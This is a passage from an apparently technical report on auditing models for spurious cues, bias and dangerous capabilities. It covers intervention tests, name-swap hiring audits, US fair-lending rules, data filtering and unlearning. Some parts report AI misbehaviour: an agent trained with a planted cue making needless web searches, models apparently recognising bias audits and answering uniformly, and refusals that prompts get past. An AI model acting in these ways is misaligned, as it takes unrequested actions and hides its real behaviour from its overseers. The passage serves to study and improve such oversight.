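A model's success with only the answer choices doesn't show that a benchmark is flawed, since eliminating false options and inferring what an examiner had in mind can require the knowledge that the benchmark is meant to test. It also doesn't show that the model ignores the question when it has one. On ARC and MMLU, the models did much better with the question than without it, so they must have used it for many items. The Super GPQA results are more worrying, because three models, including GPT-5 Mini, did about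 equally well with and without the question when they answered without reasoning. Equal scores don't prove that the models ignored the question, but a tester could check by changing the question so that a different option becomes correct.

### Removing known cues from the input

To test a particular cue, a researcher has to find it and then change it without changing the right answer. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates both steps for text classifiers. A language model proposes surface patterns, such as a negative word in the hypothesis, and writes a short program to check for each one. The researchers keep a pattern if it is associated with the same label in two separate parts of the training data. A second language model then rewrites examples to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label. The researchers conclude that the classifier uses the cue if the rewriting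 lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically reliable.

They found ten such cues in MNLI. BERT, a language model from 2018, used nine of them and RoBERTa used six, with the same result in each of three training runs. Three cues for contradiction that affected BERT had almost no effect on RoBERTa, although both models learned from the same data. One cue, "always" or "every" in the premise together with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, affected neither model. It multiplies the odds of the label "contradiction" by about ten, so ranking cues by how well they predict the label would have put it among the most suspicious.

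The counts of nine and six could be too high. When an example contained several cues, the rewriting removed them together, and the whole effect was attributed to each one. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore describe the effects as upper limits. The negative results are more secure, because a cue whose upper limit is close to zero can have little effect in these examples. The edits were fairly good. When the researchers checked 100 of them by hand, 94 had kept the correct label.

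As a control, they tried the method on film reviews, where the strongest patterns include words of praise and complaint. The method found that BERT used none of the 13 patterns they could test. They had expected this, reasoning that such words express the sentiment the model has to judge and so aren't spurious. But a sentiment classifier surely does use such words. A more likely explanation is that the edits had to preserve the review's sentiment, so other words with the same meaning would have remained or replaced the deleted ones. The result shows that the classifier doesn't need any particular word, but it may still use that word when it is present.

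### Cues that trigger a tool

A spurious cue can also affect the steps a model takes before it answers. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents, language models that can call tools while working on a problem. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, a web search tool and a Python interpreter. They then trained it on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. In each training run, they added one cue to all the factual questions, for which searching is useful. One of these cues was a line of text resembling an entry in a web index.

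They then gave the trained agent maths problems with and without the cue. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the agent searched the web in 40.1% of cases with the cue and 0.9% without it, a difference of 39.2 percentage points. For an agent trained without the cue, the difference was 1.4 points. The unnecessary searches hardly affected accuracy, which was 83.0% with the cue and 84.4% without it, so a tester who checked only final answers would have missed the problem.

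This intervention test is unusually clean because the researchers had planted the cue and could add or remove it without changing the problem. They could also study when an agent learns such a habit. Adding cues that resembled programming to the maths problems did not increase Python use on factual questions by a comparable amount. During training, the agent had improved at factual questions, from about 45% to 75%, but had made little progress in maths. Programming cues on factual questions also had little effect, raising searches by at most 3.5 points. In these experiments, the habit formed only when the agent had learned to use the tool well and the wording of the cue suited the tool.

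Yang and colleagues also varied how consistently a cue, in this case an instruction about the answer's format, accompanied factual questions. On harder maths problems, searches rose by 21.7 points when the link was perfect, by 11.7 when it held in 80% of cases, and by zero at 70%. They interpret this as a threshold. But they used one small model and a single training run for each setting, so the position of any threshold is uncertain and some of the jump could be chance.

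Changing the reward largely prevented the habit. A second language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and the agent lost half a point of reward for each unnecessary one. The cue then raised searches by no more than 0.3 points, and accuracy on the maths problems did not fall. This approach penalises the behaviour but leaves the cue in the data, so it works only for behaviour that someone thought to check for.

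### What deleting the cue achieves

If a developer deletes a cue from the training data and from every input the retrained model receives, the model can't rely on it. Deleting the cue only from the training data gives less assurance. The retrained model has had no chance to connect the cue with a label, but it hasn't learned to ignore it either, and might respond to it unpredictably.

Even complete deletion of a cue leaves the others in place. If several of them predict the label, the retrained model can rely on another, just as the refitted boiler controller relied on gauge 2. The ten cues that Ravuru and Srivastava found in MNLI include three versions of word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis. A developer who removed one version would leave two that carry much of the same information. The retrained model may pass a test for the deleted cue and still depend on one that is just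 as unreliable.

Revising a benchmark can also leave its shortcuts in place. HellaSwag is a test of common sense, and GoldenSwag is a revised version that leaves out many of its items with more than one correct answer. Balepur and colleagues ran their audit on both and found shortcuts in 31% of HellaSwag items and 34% of GoldenSwag items. To make MMLU harder, MMLU-Pro added wrong options written by language models. The share of items with shortcuts stayed at 12%, while the share in which a supposedly wrong option was actually correct rose from 10% to 22%.

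Many cues can't be deleted, since natural language inference requires a hypothesis and a model has to understand the word "never". Developers can instead try to break the link between the cue and the label. Elazar and colleagues added randomly paired sentences, labelled "neutral", to the MNLI training data. For one model, T5-large, the share of predictions that changed after a swap rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%. But the new examples were made the same way as the test, so the model may have learned mainly to recognise unrelated sentences. It could still rely on the wording of the hypothesis when the two sentences are about the same thing.

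Results were less encouraging on a test with different examples. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained their classifiers with several methods that reduce the influence of the cues they had found. They then tested the classifiers on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share many words but in which one sentence often doesn't entail the other. The best method raised BERT's accuracy by 12.6 points to 65.0%, where guessing gives about 50%. RoBERTa, which began at 74.5%, gained 4.1 points. Neither result suggests that the models had stopped relying on shared words.

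A network's reliance on a spurious cue may be spread across the network, so the quicker repair of retraining only the responsible part may not be possible. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, trained pairs of image classifiers side by side, one on clean pictures and one on pictures with an added cue, such as a faint digit in the corner that matched the label. They had the two classifiers share some blocks of layers to measure how much each block contributed to the loss of accuracy on clean pictures. No single block accounted for the loss. The early layers contributed mostly by picking up the spurious cue, and the later ones by losing information about the object. The pattern also varied with the pictures and the network design, so a repair that works for one classifier may fail for another.

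### Suppressed reliance can grow back

Deleting examples does not help when every example contains the cue. In the Waterbirds task, a classifier has to tell water birds from land birds. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, built a version in which all 2,066 training pictures showed water birds on water and land birds on land, so either the bird or the background was enough to predict the label. After ordinary training, the network was right only 51.6% of the time on its worst combination of bird and background.

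They added a penalty for relying on the background. To find out how the network represents backgrounds, they took 64 birds, placed each one on both water and land, and averaged the difference in the network's activations. This average gives a direction, which is a pattern of change across many units. The penalty trains the network so that changes in that direction have less effect on its output. When they applied the penalty at the last layer, accuracy on the worst combination rose to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the form of the penalty.

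To get this result, they had to keep updating the direction, because when they left it fixed, the network began to represent the background along a different direction, where the penalty had no effect. They recalculated the direction every 100 training steps. Each update sharply reduced the network's reliance on the background, but the reliance could grow back if too many steps passed before the next update. Updating every 50 steps was frequent enough to counter this regrowth, and accuracy on the worst combination rose from about 85% to 95%.

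Fel and colleagues explain the regrowth with a simplified linear network. Reliance on the background returns as long as it could help reduce the network's remaining errors, and it returns faster the better the background predicts them, in direct proportion. The regrowth stops once the network has converged, because further training no longer improves it. A developer who measures reliance just after an update could therefore see a temporary low. Resuming training later, with new data or without the penalty, may also make the background useful to the network again.

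Testing whether the network still represents the background would not show whether it uses that information. With some forms of the penalty, a simple detector could still read the background from the activations almost perfectly, even though the classifier had largely stopped relying on it. A simple detector can also fail when the information is still present. LEACE, a method for erasing a concept from a network's activations, reduced a simple detector at the treated layer to about the level of guessing, but a more flexible detector still scored above 0.98 out of 1, and simple detectors worked again two layers later. The more direct check is to put the same bird on both backgrounds and compare the outputs, as the researchers did with their test pictures.

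### Before a release and before reusing the data

An overseer deciding whether to release a model should run an intervention test on that model with the prompt and tools it will have in deployment. The test should include edits that ought to change the answer, like the rewritten premises, and edits that ought not to, like the added web-index line. Both are needed because a model that ignored its input would pass the second kind. For an agent, the tester should also record the steps it takes, since an unnecessary search or request for data may not show up in the answer.

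An overseer deciding whether to rely on a data set again needs a retraining test. If a model trained on only the hypotheses in SNLI, without the premises, scores 69%, then another model's score of 75% is weak evidence that it can do inference, even though 75% is more than twice what guessing would give. The 69% result is also a reason to be cautious about training the next model on those pairs, whether or not the current model relies on cues in the hypotheses.

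A low partial-input score is less informative because some cues involve both parts of the input. For example, a model given only the hypothesis can't detect which words the hypothesis shares with the premise, so its score would be no higher even if shared words revealed every answer in the collection. If a developer finds a cue and retrains without it, the new model needs its own intervention test before release.

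## Auditing a model for bias

A bias audit checks a model for unequal treatment linked to a protected attribute, such as sex or race. "Bias" can refer to at least four things. The model's output may change when the protected attribute in the input changes. Its decisions may favour one group, whatever the reason. It may use a proxy, a permitted feature that carries information about the protected attribute. Or another model might be just as accurate and treat the groups more equally. A model can pass a test for one of these and fail a test for another.

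### One lender, three models

Suppose a lender has 100 male and 100 female applicants, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women would repay a loan. Its training procedure can produce only models that approve everyone with one characteristic. The original model approves men and refuses women. It is right about the 60 men who would repay and the 60 women who would not, which is 60% of all applicants.

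The lender then deletes sex from the data and retrains the model. The new model approves anyone with a store card from a menswear chain, which 90 of the men and 10 of the women have. Of these cardholders, 55 men and 5 women would repay. The model is right about these 60 people and about the 60 people without a card who would not repay, so its accuracy is again 60%.

An auditor who changes the sex on an application cannot change the new model's decision, because the model has no input for sex. Yet the model approves 90% of men and 10% of women. The store card is a strong proxy for sex. Someone who guessed that every cardholder was a man and everyone else a woman would be right 90% of the time.

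The lender's data also show who pays bills on time. Half of the men and half of the women do, and of these, 35 men and 25 women would repay. A model that approved the people who pay on time would also be right in 60% of cases.

| | Approves men | Approves cardholders | Approves punctual payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Men approved | 100% | 90% | 50% |
| Women approved | 0% | 10% | 50% |
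| Approved among men who would repay | 100% | 91.7% | 58.3% |
| Approved among women who would repay | 0% | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| Decisions that change when the auditor changes the applicant's sex | 100% | 0% | 0% |

### Matching fairness criteria to tests

Researchers have proposed many formal fairness criteria. Raskutti and colleagues treat each one as a requirement that the protected attribute be irrelevant in a particular sense, and this makes it easier to see which test each criterion needs.

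Demographic parity requires the decision to be statistically independent of the attribute, so the lender would have to approve men and women at the same rate. Equalized odds requires independence among people with the same true outcome. The lender would have to approve men and women at the same rate among applicants who would repay, and also among those who would not. Equality of opportunity requires equal approval rates only among applicants who would repay.

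The store-card model fails all three criteria. The model based on punctual payment satisfies demographic parity but misses equality of opportunity by about four percentage points. A perfect model would approve exactly the people who would repay, 60% of the men and 40% of the women. It would satisfy equalized odds but fail demographic parity, so the auditor has to choose a criterion before using the numbers to decide whether a model is biased.

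Individual fairness requires similar people to receive similar decisions. Raskutti and colleagues express this as a property of the model, whose output should not change when only the applicant's attribute changes. The store-card model satisfies this condition automatically. The informal requirement is more demanding, since a man with the card and a woman without it might be alike in every way that affects repayment.

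Counterfactual fairness requires that the model would have made the same decision if the applicant's sex, and everything sex causally affects, had been different. If being a man makes someone more likely to shop at a menswear chain, changing an applicant's sex also changes the chance of having the chain's card, so the store-card model fails. An auditor can't detect this by editing only the entry for sex, and also needs a causal account of which other features sex affects.

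A feature passes the proxy fairness criterion if it gives no information about the protected attribute once all the other features are known. Redundancy can therefore hide a proxy. If the lender's file recorded the store card in two identical columns, both would pass. Because the criterion concerns the data, it can also fail a feature that the model never uses. An auditor should therefore check groups of features together, then change the suspicious ones in the input to see whether the model's output changes.

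| Audit question | Test | Matching criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Does the output change with the protected attribute? | Intervention test on the attribute | Individual fairness, or counterfactual fairness if the auditor also changes everything the attribute affects |
| Do outcomes differ between groups? | Comparison of the model's actual decisions | Demographic parity, or equalized odds and equality of opportunity if the true outcomes are known |
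| Do permitted features act as proxies? | Prediction of the attribute from the features, then an intervention test on those features | Proxy fairness, which covers only the prediction |
| Could an equally accurate model treat groups more equally? | Training other models and comparing them | None of its own, but any criterion for decisions can rank the candidates |

There is no separate criterion for the search for a model that treats groups more equally. Each criterion describes a single model or data set, while the search concerns a whole Rashomon set, meaning all the models that perform about equally well on the same data.

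### When dropping sex costs no accuracy

The lender could also misread its retraining test in the other direction. The original model based its predictions on sex alone, but accuracy was 60% both with and without sex in the data, so a manager might announce that the model never used it.

The original model makes the wrong decision for 40% of applicants. If an auditor scrambles the entries for sex, the model is wrong for 50%, so its reliance on sex is 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25. The retrained model is also wrong for 40% of applicants, so algorithm reliance on sex, written as the same kind of ratio, is 0.4 / 0.4 = 1, which means no reliance.

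The retraining result shows that the lender can leave sex out of its next model without losing accuracy, but it is no defence against a complaint from a woman who was refused a loan based on the original model. To investigate her complaint, an auditor needs to change the sex listed on applications and check whether the original model's decisions change, so the lender should keep a copy of any model it replaces.

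### Studying COMPAS through imitations

An auditor can't run such a test without access to the model. Fisher and colleagues looked for an indirect way to study COMPAS, a proprietary score that predicts reoffending. They used model class reliance, the range of how much different well-performing models rely on a given variable.

Fisher and colleagues used public records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They trained models to predict each defendant's COMPAS score for violent reoffending, rather than whether the defendant reoffended. The models could use five facts: age, number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony, which they called "admissible", and race and sex, which they called "inadmissible". They fitted a reference model on 500 defendants, used the rest for measurement, and accepted any model whose loss was no more than roughly 10% above the reference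 model's.

Among the acceptable imitations, reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, meaning that scrambling both raised an imitation's loss by at most 56%. Allowing for chance in the sample raised that upper limit to 1.73. Reliance on the admissible facts ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. Fisher and colleagues concluded that race and sex play at most a modest role in the COMPAS score, and a smaller one than the admissible facts do.

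Applying these ranges to COMPAS requires assuming that at least one good imitation relied on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on proxies for them that are missing from the data. This is weaker than assuming that COMPAS has the same mathematical form as the imitations. But nobody can check the weaker assumption without access to COMPAS, which also uses information that the imitations lacked.

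Even if the assumption holds, the study can't show that COMPAS uses race or sex, because the range starts at 1.00 and some good imitations may ignore both. COMPAS is known not to use race explicitly, so the main concern is proxies, which the study can't rule out either. Police arrest some groups disproportionately for misdemeanours and drug offences, so the number of prior offences can act as a proxy for race. The study counts any influence of race through that number as influence of the admissible facts. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that a feature can be both a reasonable predictor of risk and a proxy.

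In a retraining test, the model trained without race and sex had 0.94 times the loss of the model trained with them, so leaving them out slightly improved predictions on new cases. But this figure doesn't set an upper limit on how much COMPAS, or a model that imitates it well, could rely on race and sex.

### Swapping names on applications

Many bias audits of language models copy a method from labour economics, in which researchers send employers identical applications under names that suggest different races or sexes.

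In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models on 6,006 real US job postings. For each posting, they wrote four pairs of candidate profiles, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. The two profiles in a pair were identical except for the name, which was distinctively Black on one and distinctively White on the other. The model saw one profile at a time and answered "yes" or "no" on whether to offer the candidate a phone interview.

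GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, answered yes 2.12 percentage points more often for White names than for Black names. An earlier field experiment with 108 large US companies had found a gap of 1.6 points. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names, and seven significantly favoured Black names even after a correction for testing many models. The largest gap was 3.01 points, for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models with results for sex favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

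Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training to make models behave acceptably reversed the bias. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and the trend across generations is weak evidence because it starts from a single 2023 model. The evidence that models differ from each other is stronger. Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model from the same family as the one with the 3.01-point gap, had a gap of only 0.16 points, which could be due to chance. Auditors can therefore learn little about one model by auditing another from the same family.

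The average gap also understates how often a name changed the decision. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total. Most of these differences cancelled out in the average, because some favoured the Black name and others the White one. Some of the differences may have come from the particular names rather than from race. An auditor could check this by also comparing pairs of names that suggest the same race.

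*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in nearly one million résumé summaries from four models. Changing the name on a résumé hardly affected the facts in the summary, but it subtly affected the evaluative language, mostly at the extremes and especially in open-source models. When a language model made simulated hiring decisions from the summaries, changing the name made those decisions unstable in both directions rather than consistently harming one group. An audit that compares only averages could miss these effects.

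### How the audit affects its result

Other name-swapping audits have found almost no evidence of bias. For *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, consumer lending and medical triage. They took 12 applications or case files in each field and varied the name on each, using 40 names chosen to suggest four races and two sexes. The models rated candidates from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

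A result of this kind is informative only if the audit could have detected a real bias. To check, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to the triage rankings. They recovered a disparity of 0.50 rank positions as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish disparities of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. With more data, they could rule out a penalty in the hiring rankings as large as the one an earlier study had reported for charitable aid, but they could not rule out one that large for lending or triage. Their findings don't necessarily conflict with those of Gao and colleagues. An average over five models can hide a gap in one of them, and Gao and colleagues tested many more applications per model.

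The models also seemed to recognise the simplest version of the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave them the same application under four names, the models ranked all four candidates equally every time. They did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models described a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The ties may simply be the sensible answer to identical applications, but whatever the reason for them, they don't show how a model ranks candidates who really differ.

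Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also mixed stronger and weaker applications, balanced so that every race appeared equally often at each level of quality. In these rankings, being listed first moved a candidate up by 0.11 positions, which was comparable to or larger than any difference between groups.

One of their checks shows how easily an audit can go wrong. When they reworded the instructions, the ratings seemed to shift against Black names by 0.32 points. But the groups had received different applications in that part of the study. Comparing ratings of the same applications showed a shift of only 0.01 points.

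### What else a name changes

The main objection to these audits is that a name can suggest that someone is poor or foreign, as well as their race or sex. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their design can't separate race from the social and economic associations of names. Using several names for each race helps only if those names differ in their other associations. If every name that suggests a Black applicant also suggests a poor one, a model that penalises poverty will give the same results as one that penalises race.

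Strictly speaking, these audits measure reliance on names. A gap between applications that differ only in the name is still unequal treatment of the people who have those names. But the audit doesn't establish which association with the name caused the gap, and a developer would need to know that to fix it.

Swapping names can also change too little, because real applicants differ in their addresses, schools and ways of writing as well. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone, and a study of nine open-weight models in which the prose of résumés revealed demographic identity even after identifying details were removed. Writing style can therefore act as a proxy, like the store card. A model could treat the names in every pair equally and still favour one group of real applicants,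 so an overseer also needs to compare outcomes on real applications.

### The reasons for refusing credit

US rules on credit and hiring require evidence about different things. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits lenders from discriminating by sex, race and other protected attributes. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applies it through Regulation B.

Under section 1002.9 of Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific main reasons, or explain how to request them. The official commentary requires the reasons to describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. Identifying those factors means explaining the deployed model. If the store-card model rejects a woman's application, the true reason is that she lacks the card. A retraining test can't supply that reason. An explanation method that credits correlated features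 can't either, because it might name a feature the model never used, as happened with body mass index in the health survey.

An accurate reason for a refusal can still hide bias. The woman who was refused learns that she lacked a store card, but she doesn't learn that 90% of men have one.

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April, changed several parts of the regulation but not section 1002.9. According to the agency's page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, a separate rule of 1 May removed prices and reasons for denial from the data the agency collects on small-business lending. Outside auditors will therefore have less information for comparing how lenders treat different groups.

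### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group can also be unlawful, even if nobody intended the harm. The business can defend the practice by showing that it serves a legitimate need, but the defence can fail if a less discriminatory alternative would meet that need as well.

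The search for an alternative covers models that the lender could train, so whether the deployed model uses sex doesn't matter here. The model based on punctual payment is a strong candidate because it is as accurate as the store-card model and approves equal shares of men and women. A failed search doesn't prove that no such model exists.

Regulation B had recognised disparate impact, as the "effects test", since 1977. The April 2026 rule removed the test and states that the Act does not provide for one. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The CFPB still prohibits proxies "designed or applied with the intention" of favouring or disadvantaging people by protected attribute. A manager who chose the store card to keep women out would therefore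 break the rule, but the lender apparently would not if the training procedure selected the card and nobody intended the result. A lender that discovers the disparity and keeps the model anyway is harder to judge.

The agency argues that the Act prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" certain attributes and does not mention effects. It also worries that liability for effects would push lenders to consider those attributes when designing their policies. This concern has some basis, because comparing the fairness of alternative models requires information about applicants' sex or race. But a lender can use that information to choose between models without giving it to the models. Opponents cite the Act's history, including a 1976 Senate report that said courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices. Many also argued that the effects test had become more important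 with the growth of AI.

The Supreme Court has not decided whether the Act covers disparate impact. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued over the rule on 29 October. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* calls this the second lawsuit against the rule.

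Other federal agencies have retreated too. A 2025 executive order set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability as far as possible. Berry's (2026) *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* reports that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing such claims in August 2026. But the Supreme Court has recognised disparate-impact claims under federal employment and housing laws, so alternatives can still matter in private lawsuits about hiring or home loans. In June 2026, a federal judge ruled that Workday, which sells hiring software, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. Lenders also have to consider state law. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states that keep strict rules against discrimination.

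### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent bias audits of automated tools for hiring and promotion, and employers must publish a summary of the results. The law took effect in July 2023, and Gao and colleagues listed it among current rules in June 2026.

The audit compares outcomes, mainly through the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If an employer used the store-card model to choose candidates, the ratio for women would be 10 / 90, or about 0.11. Under a common rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no pass mark. The law also doesn't require the auditor to change anyone's sex in the input or look for a better model.

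The impact ratio can also look reassuring when a model responds to names. Suppose a tool selected 50% of candidates with White names and 2.12 percentage points fewer of those with Black names, the gap that Gao and colleagues measured for GPT-3.5-turbo. The ratio for candidates with Black names would be about 0.96, well above 0.8, even though the two groups had submitted identical profiles.

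## Removing a dangerous capability

Some abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, are so dangerous that a developer would rather the model not have them. Training a model to refuse requests for such help leaves the ability in place, and people keep finding prompts that get past the refusals. The developer can instead try to remove the ability, either by training a new model on data that leaves out the relevant material (data filtering) or by altering an existing model so that it behaves as if it had never learned the material (unlearning).

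Much of the knowledge behind dangerous capabilities also has good uses. Virology, for example, helps people make vaccines as well as weapons. Researchers therefore measure what a model loses both within the target subject and outside it. They also measure how easily someone could restore the lost knowledge.

### Filtering the data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering on language models with 6.9 billion weights, which they trained from scratch. They had another language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons. For each training document with at least two of these terms, a small classifier then judged from context whether the document was really about the target subject. About 92% of documents had fewer than two of the terms and were kept without being classified, so the classifier took less than 1% of the computation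 needed for training.

The stronger filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the list of terms had flagged. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase with more specialised text. The weaker filter used the classifier in the final phase and removed 4.96% of the documents there. All the models were trained on the same amount of text, so those given filtered data were trained on some of the permitted text more than once.

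O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest option gets 46% of its questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. The team therefore left out the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model scores each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their scores on unrelated subjects hardly changed.

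These results apply to the filtered models. The unfiltered model, which had the same design, got about half of the standard WMDP-Bio questions right, and filtering the data for a later model would not change its score.

Dropping whole documents also removes a lot of harmless text, and it misses dangerous passages in documents on other topics. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so Rathi and Radford tried to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens. In one version, the model received those tokens as input but was not trained to predict them, and in another, a placeholder replaced them.

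For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did. The largest model trained with placeholders in place of filtered tokens predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the equivalent unfiltered model used about 1/30 of the computation. On two medical exams, the models trained on filtered data scored close to chance.

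One objection to filtering is that a model must have learned about dangerous material to recognise and refuse requests for it. Rathi and Radford found the opposite for token filtering. After the same refusal training, the model trained with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary requests. They suggest that it only had to distinguish unfamiliar subjects from familiar ones. By contrast, the model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Filtering to remove a disposition, such as a tendency to write toxic text, is a different problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

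### Altering the trained model

Training a large model again is expensive, which is the main attraction of unlearning. A widely used method is representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, which *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced together with the test that O'Brien and colleagues used. The developer collects some texts on the subject to forget and some ordinary texts to retain, and chooses one layer of the network. Further training then pushes the layer's activations on the forget texts towards a fixed random pattern, while keeping its activations on the retain texts close to what they were. In the notation of *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified, training minimises

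L = ‖M(x_U) − c·u‖² + β ‖M(x_R) − M₀(x_R)‖²

M(x) is the activations at the chosen layer when the model processes text x, and M₀(x) is the same activations before unlearning began. x_U is a text to forget and x_R a text to retain. The random direction u has length 1, c sets the target size of the meaningless activations, and β sets the weight given to retained texts. When the first term is small, later layers receive something close to noise whenever the subject comes up, so the model answers badly.

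*The WMDP Benchmark* reported that RMU lowered scores on hazardous knowledge while preserving general ability in areas such as biology and computer science. But RMU's formula only requires activations at one layer to look random for certain texts. The weights that hold the knowledge can stay mostly unchanged if the path from them to the answer is disrupted. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes similar findings that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" that suppresses a capability without removing it.

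The developer can also switch off components. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found sets of attention heads whose removal damages a particular ability. This damage doesn't prove that the ability was stored in those heads or that it is now gone. Cutting the cable between the boiler's controller and its valve stops the valve from opening, but the rule for setting the valve is still in the controller. A head may likewise carry information that other parts of the network store. The knowledge may also exist in several places, and other components can compensate for a missing one. The paper distinguishes its aim of damaging performance to locate an ability from the aim of reliably removing knowledge.

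### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Switching off components would remove knowledge more dependably if the developer could decide in advance where the network stores it. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, do this with selective gradient masking. Before training, they set aside a small part of the network for the dangerous subject. In their main experiment, they set aside one of the 32 attention heads in each transformer block and 64 of the 4,096 units in the block's feedforward layer.

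Training then treats three kinds of text differently:

| Text | While the model reads it | Weights that change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as dangerous | The whole network is active | Only the weights set aside |
| Labelled as safe | The weights set aside are switched off | Only the other weights |
| Unlabelled | The whole network is active | All weights |

Training on safe text with the special weights switched off teaches the rest of the network to work without them. When training ends, the developer sets those weights to zero. Although this step is an intervention on a finished model, the earlier training makes the result resemble a model trained on filtered data.

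The method is most useful when the labels are incomplete. Shilov and colleagues trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. A filter would have let all of it through. After they set the special weights to zero, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. This is probably because once the special weights start handling Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes those weights. Measurements of how strongly each kind of text updated each group of weights supported this explanation.

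They then trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, using Wikipedia's topic labels to remove biology. At any given level of general ability, the model had less knowledge of biology than models trained on filtered articles. It needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) developed the idea further in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* by giving each sensitive subject its own removable module. One model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, which could be switched on or off to give different users different versions. For comparison, they also trained models on filtered data. With one module per subject, the modular model came close to the filtered ones at every size from 50 million to 5 billion weights, although they trained only one model at each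 of the two largest sizes. Training it took a fifth as much compute as training five filtered models.

Each model's score is the share of an unfiltered model's training that would give the same loss, so a lower score on a removed subject means better removal. When half the training data had no labels, the filtered model scored 0.85 on the removed subjects and the modular model scored 0.60. Filtering is therefore the better standard only if the filter finds most of the material. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) has since reported experiments that added removable modules to already trained models of up to 32 billion weights.

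Confining knowledge is much harder once a model has learned it. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tried to move hazardous knowledge from a trained model's existing experts (sub-networks that each handle part of the input) into new ones that the developer could remove. With Shilov and colleagues' masking rule alone, the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP questions after the researchers removed the new experts. The rule keeps further training on the subject from changing the old experts, but it doesn't remove the knowledge already in them. Additional training to remove that knowledge helped, but much of it remained until a separate clean-up step.

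### How quickly the capability comes back

A model that gives no useful answers about a removed subject may be ignorant of it, or it may have knowledge that it no longer expresses. Relearning tests try to distinguish the two by measuring how much further training on the subject the model needs to perform as well as one that learned it normally. Any model can learn, so the test also needs a comparison model whose training data was filtered to remove the subject, to show how much training is needed when starting close to ignorance. If the unlearned model recovers with much less training, it probably retained some of the knowledge.

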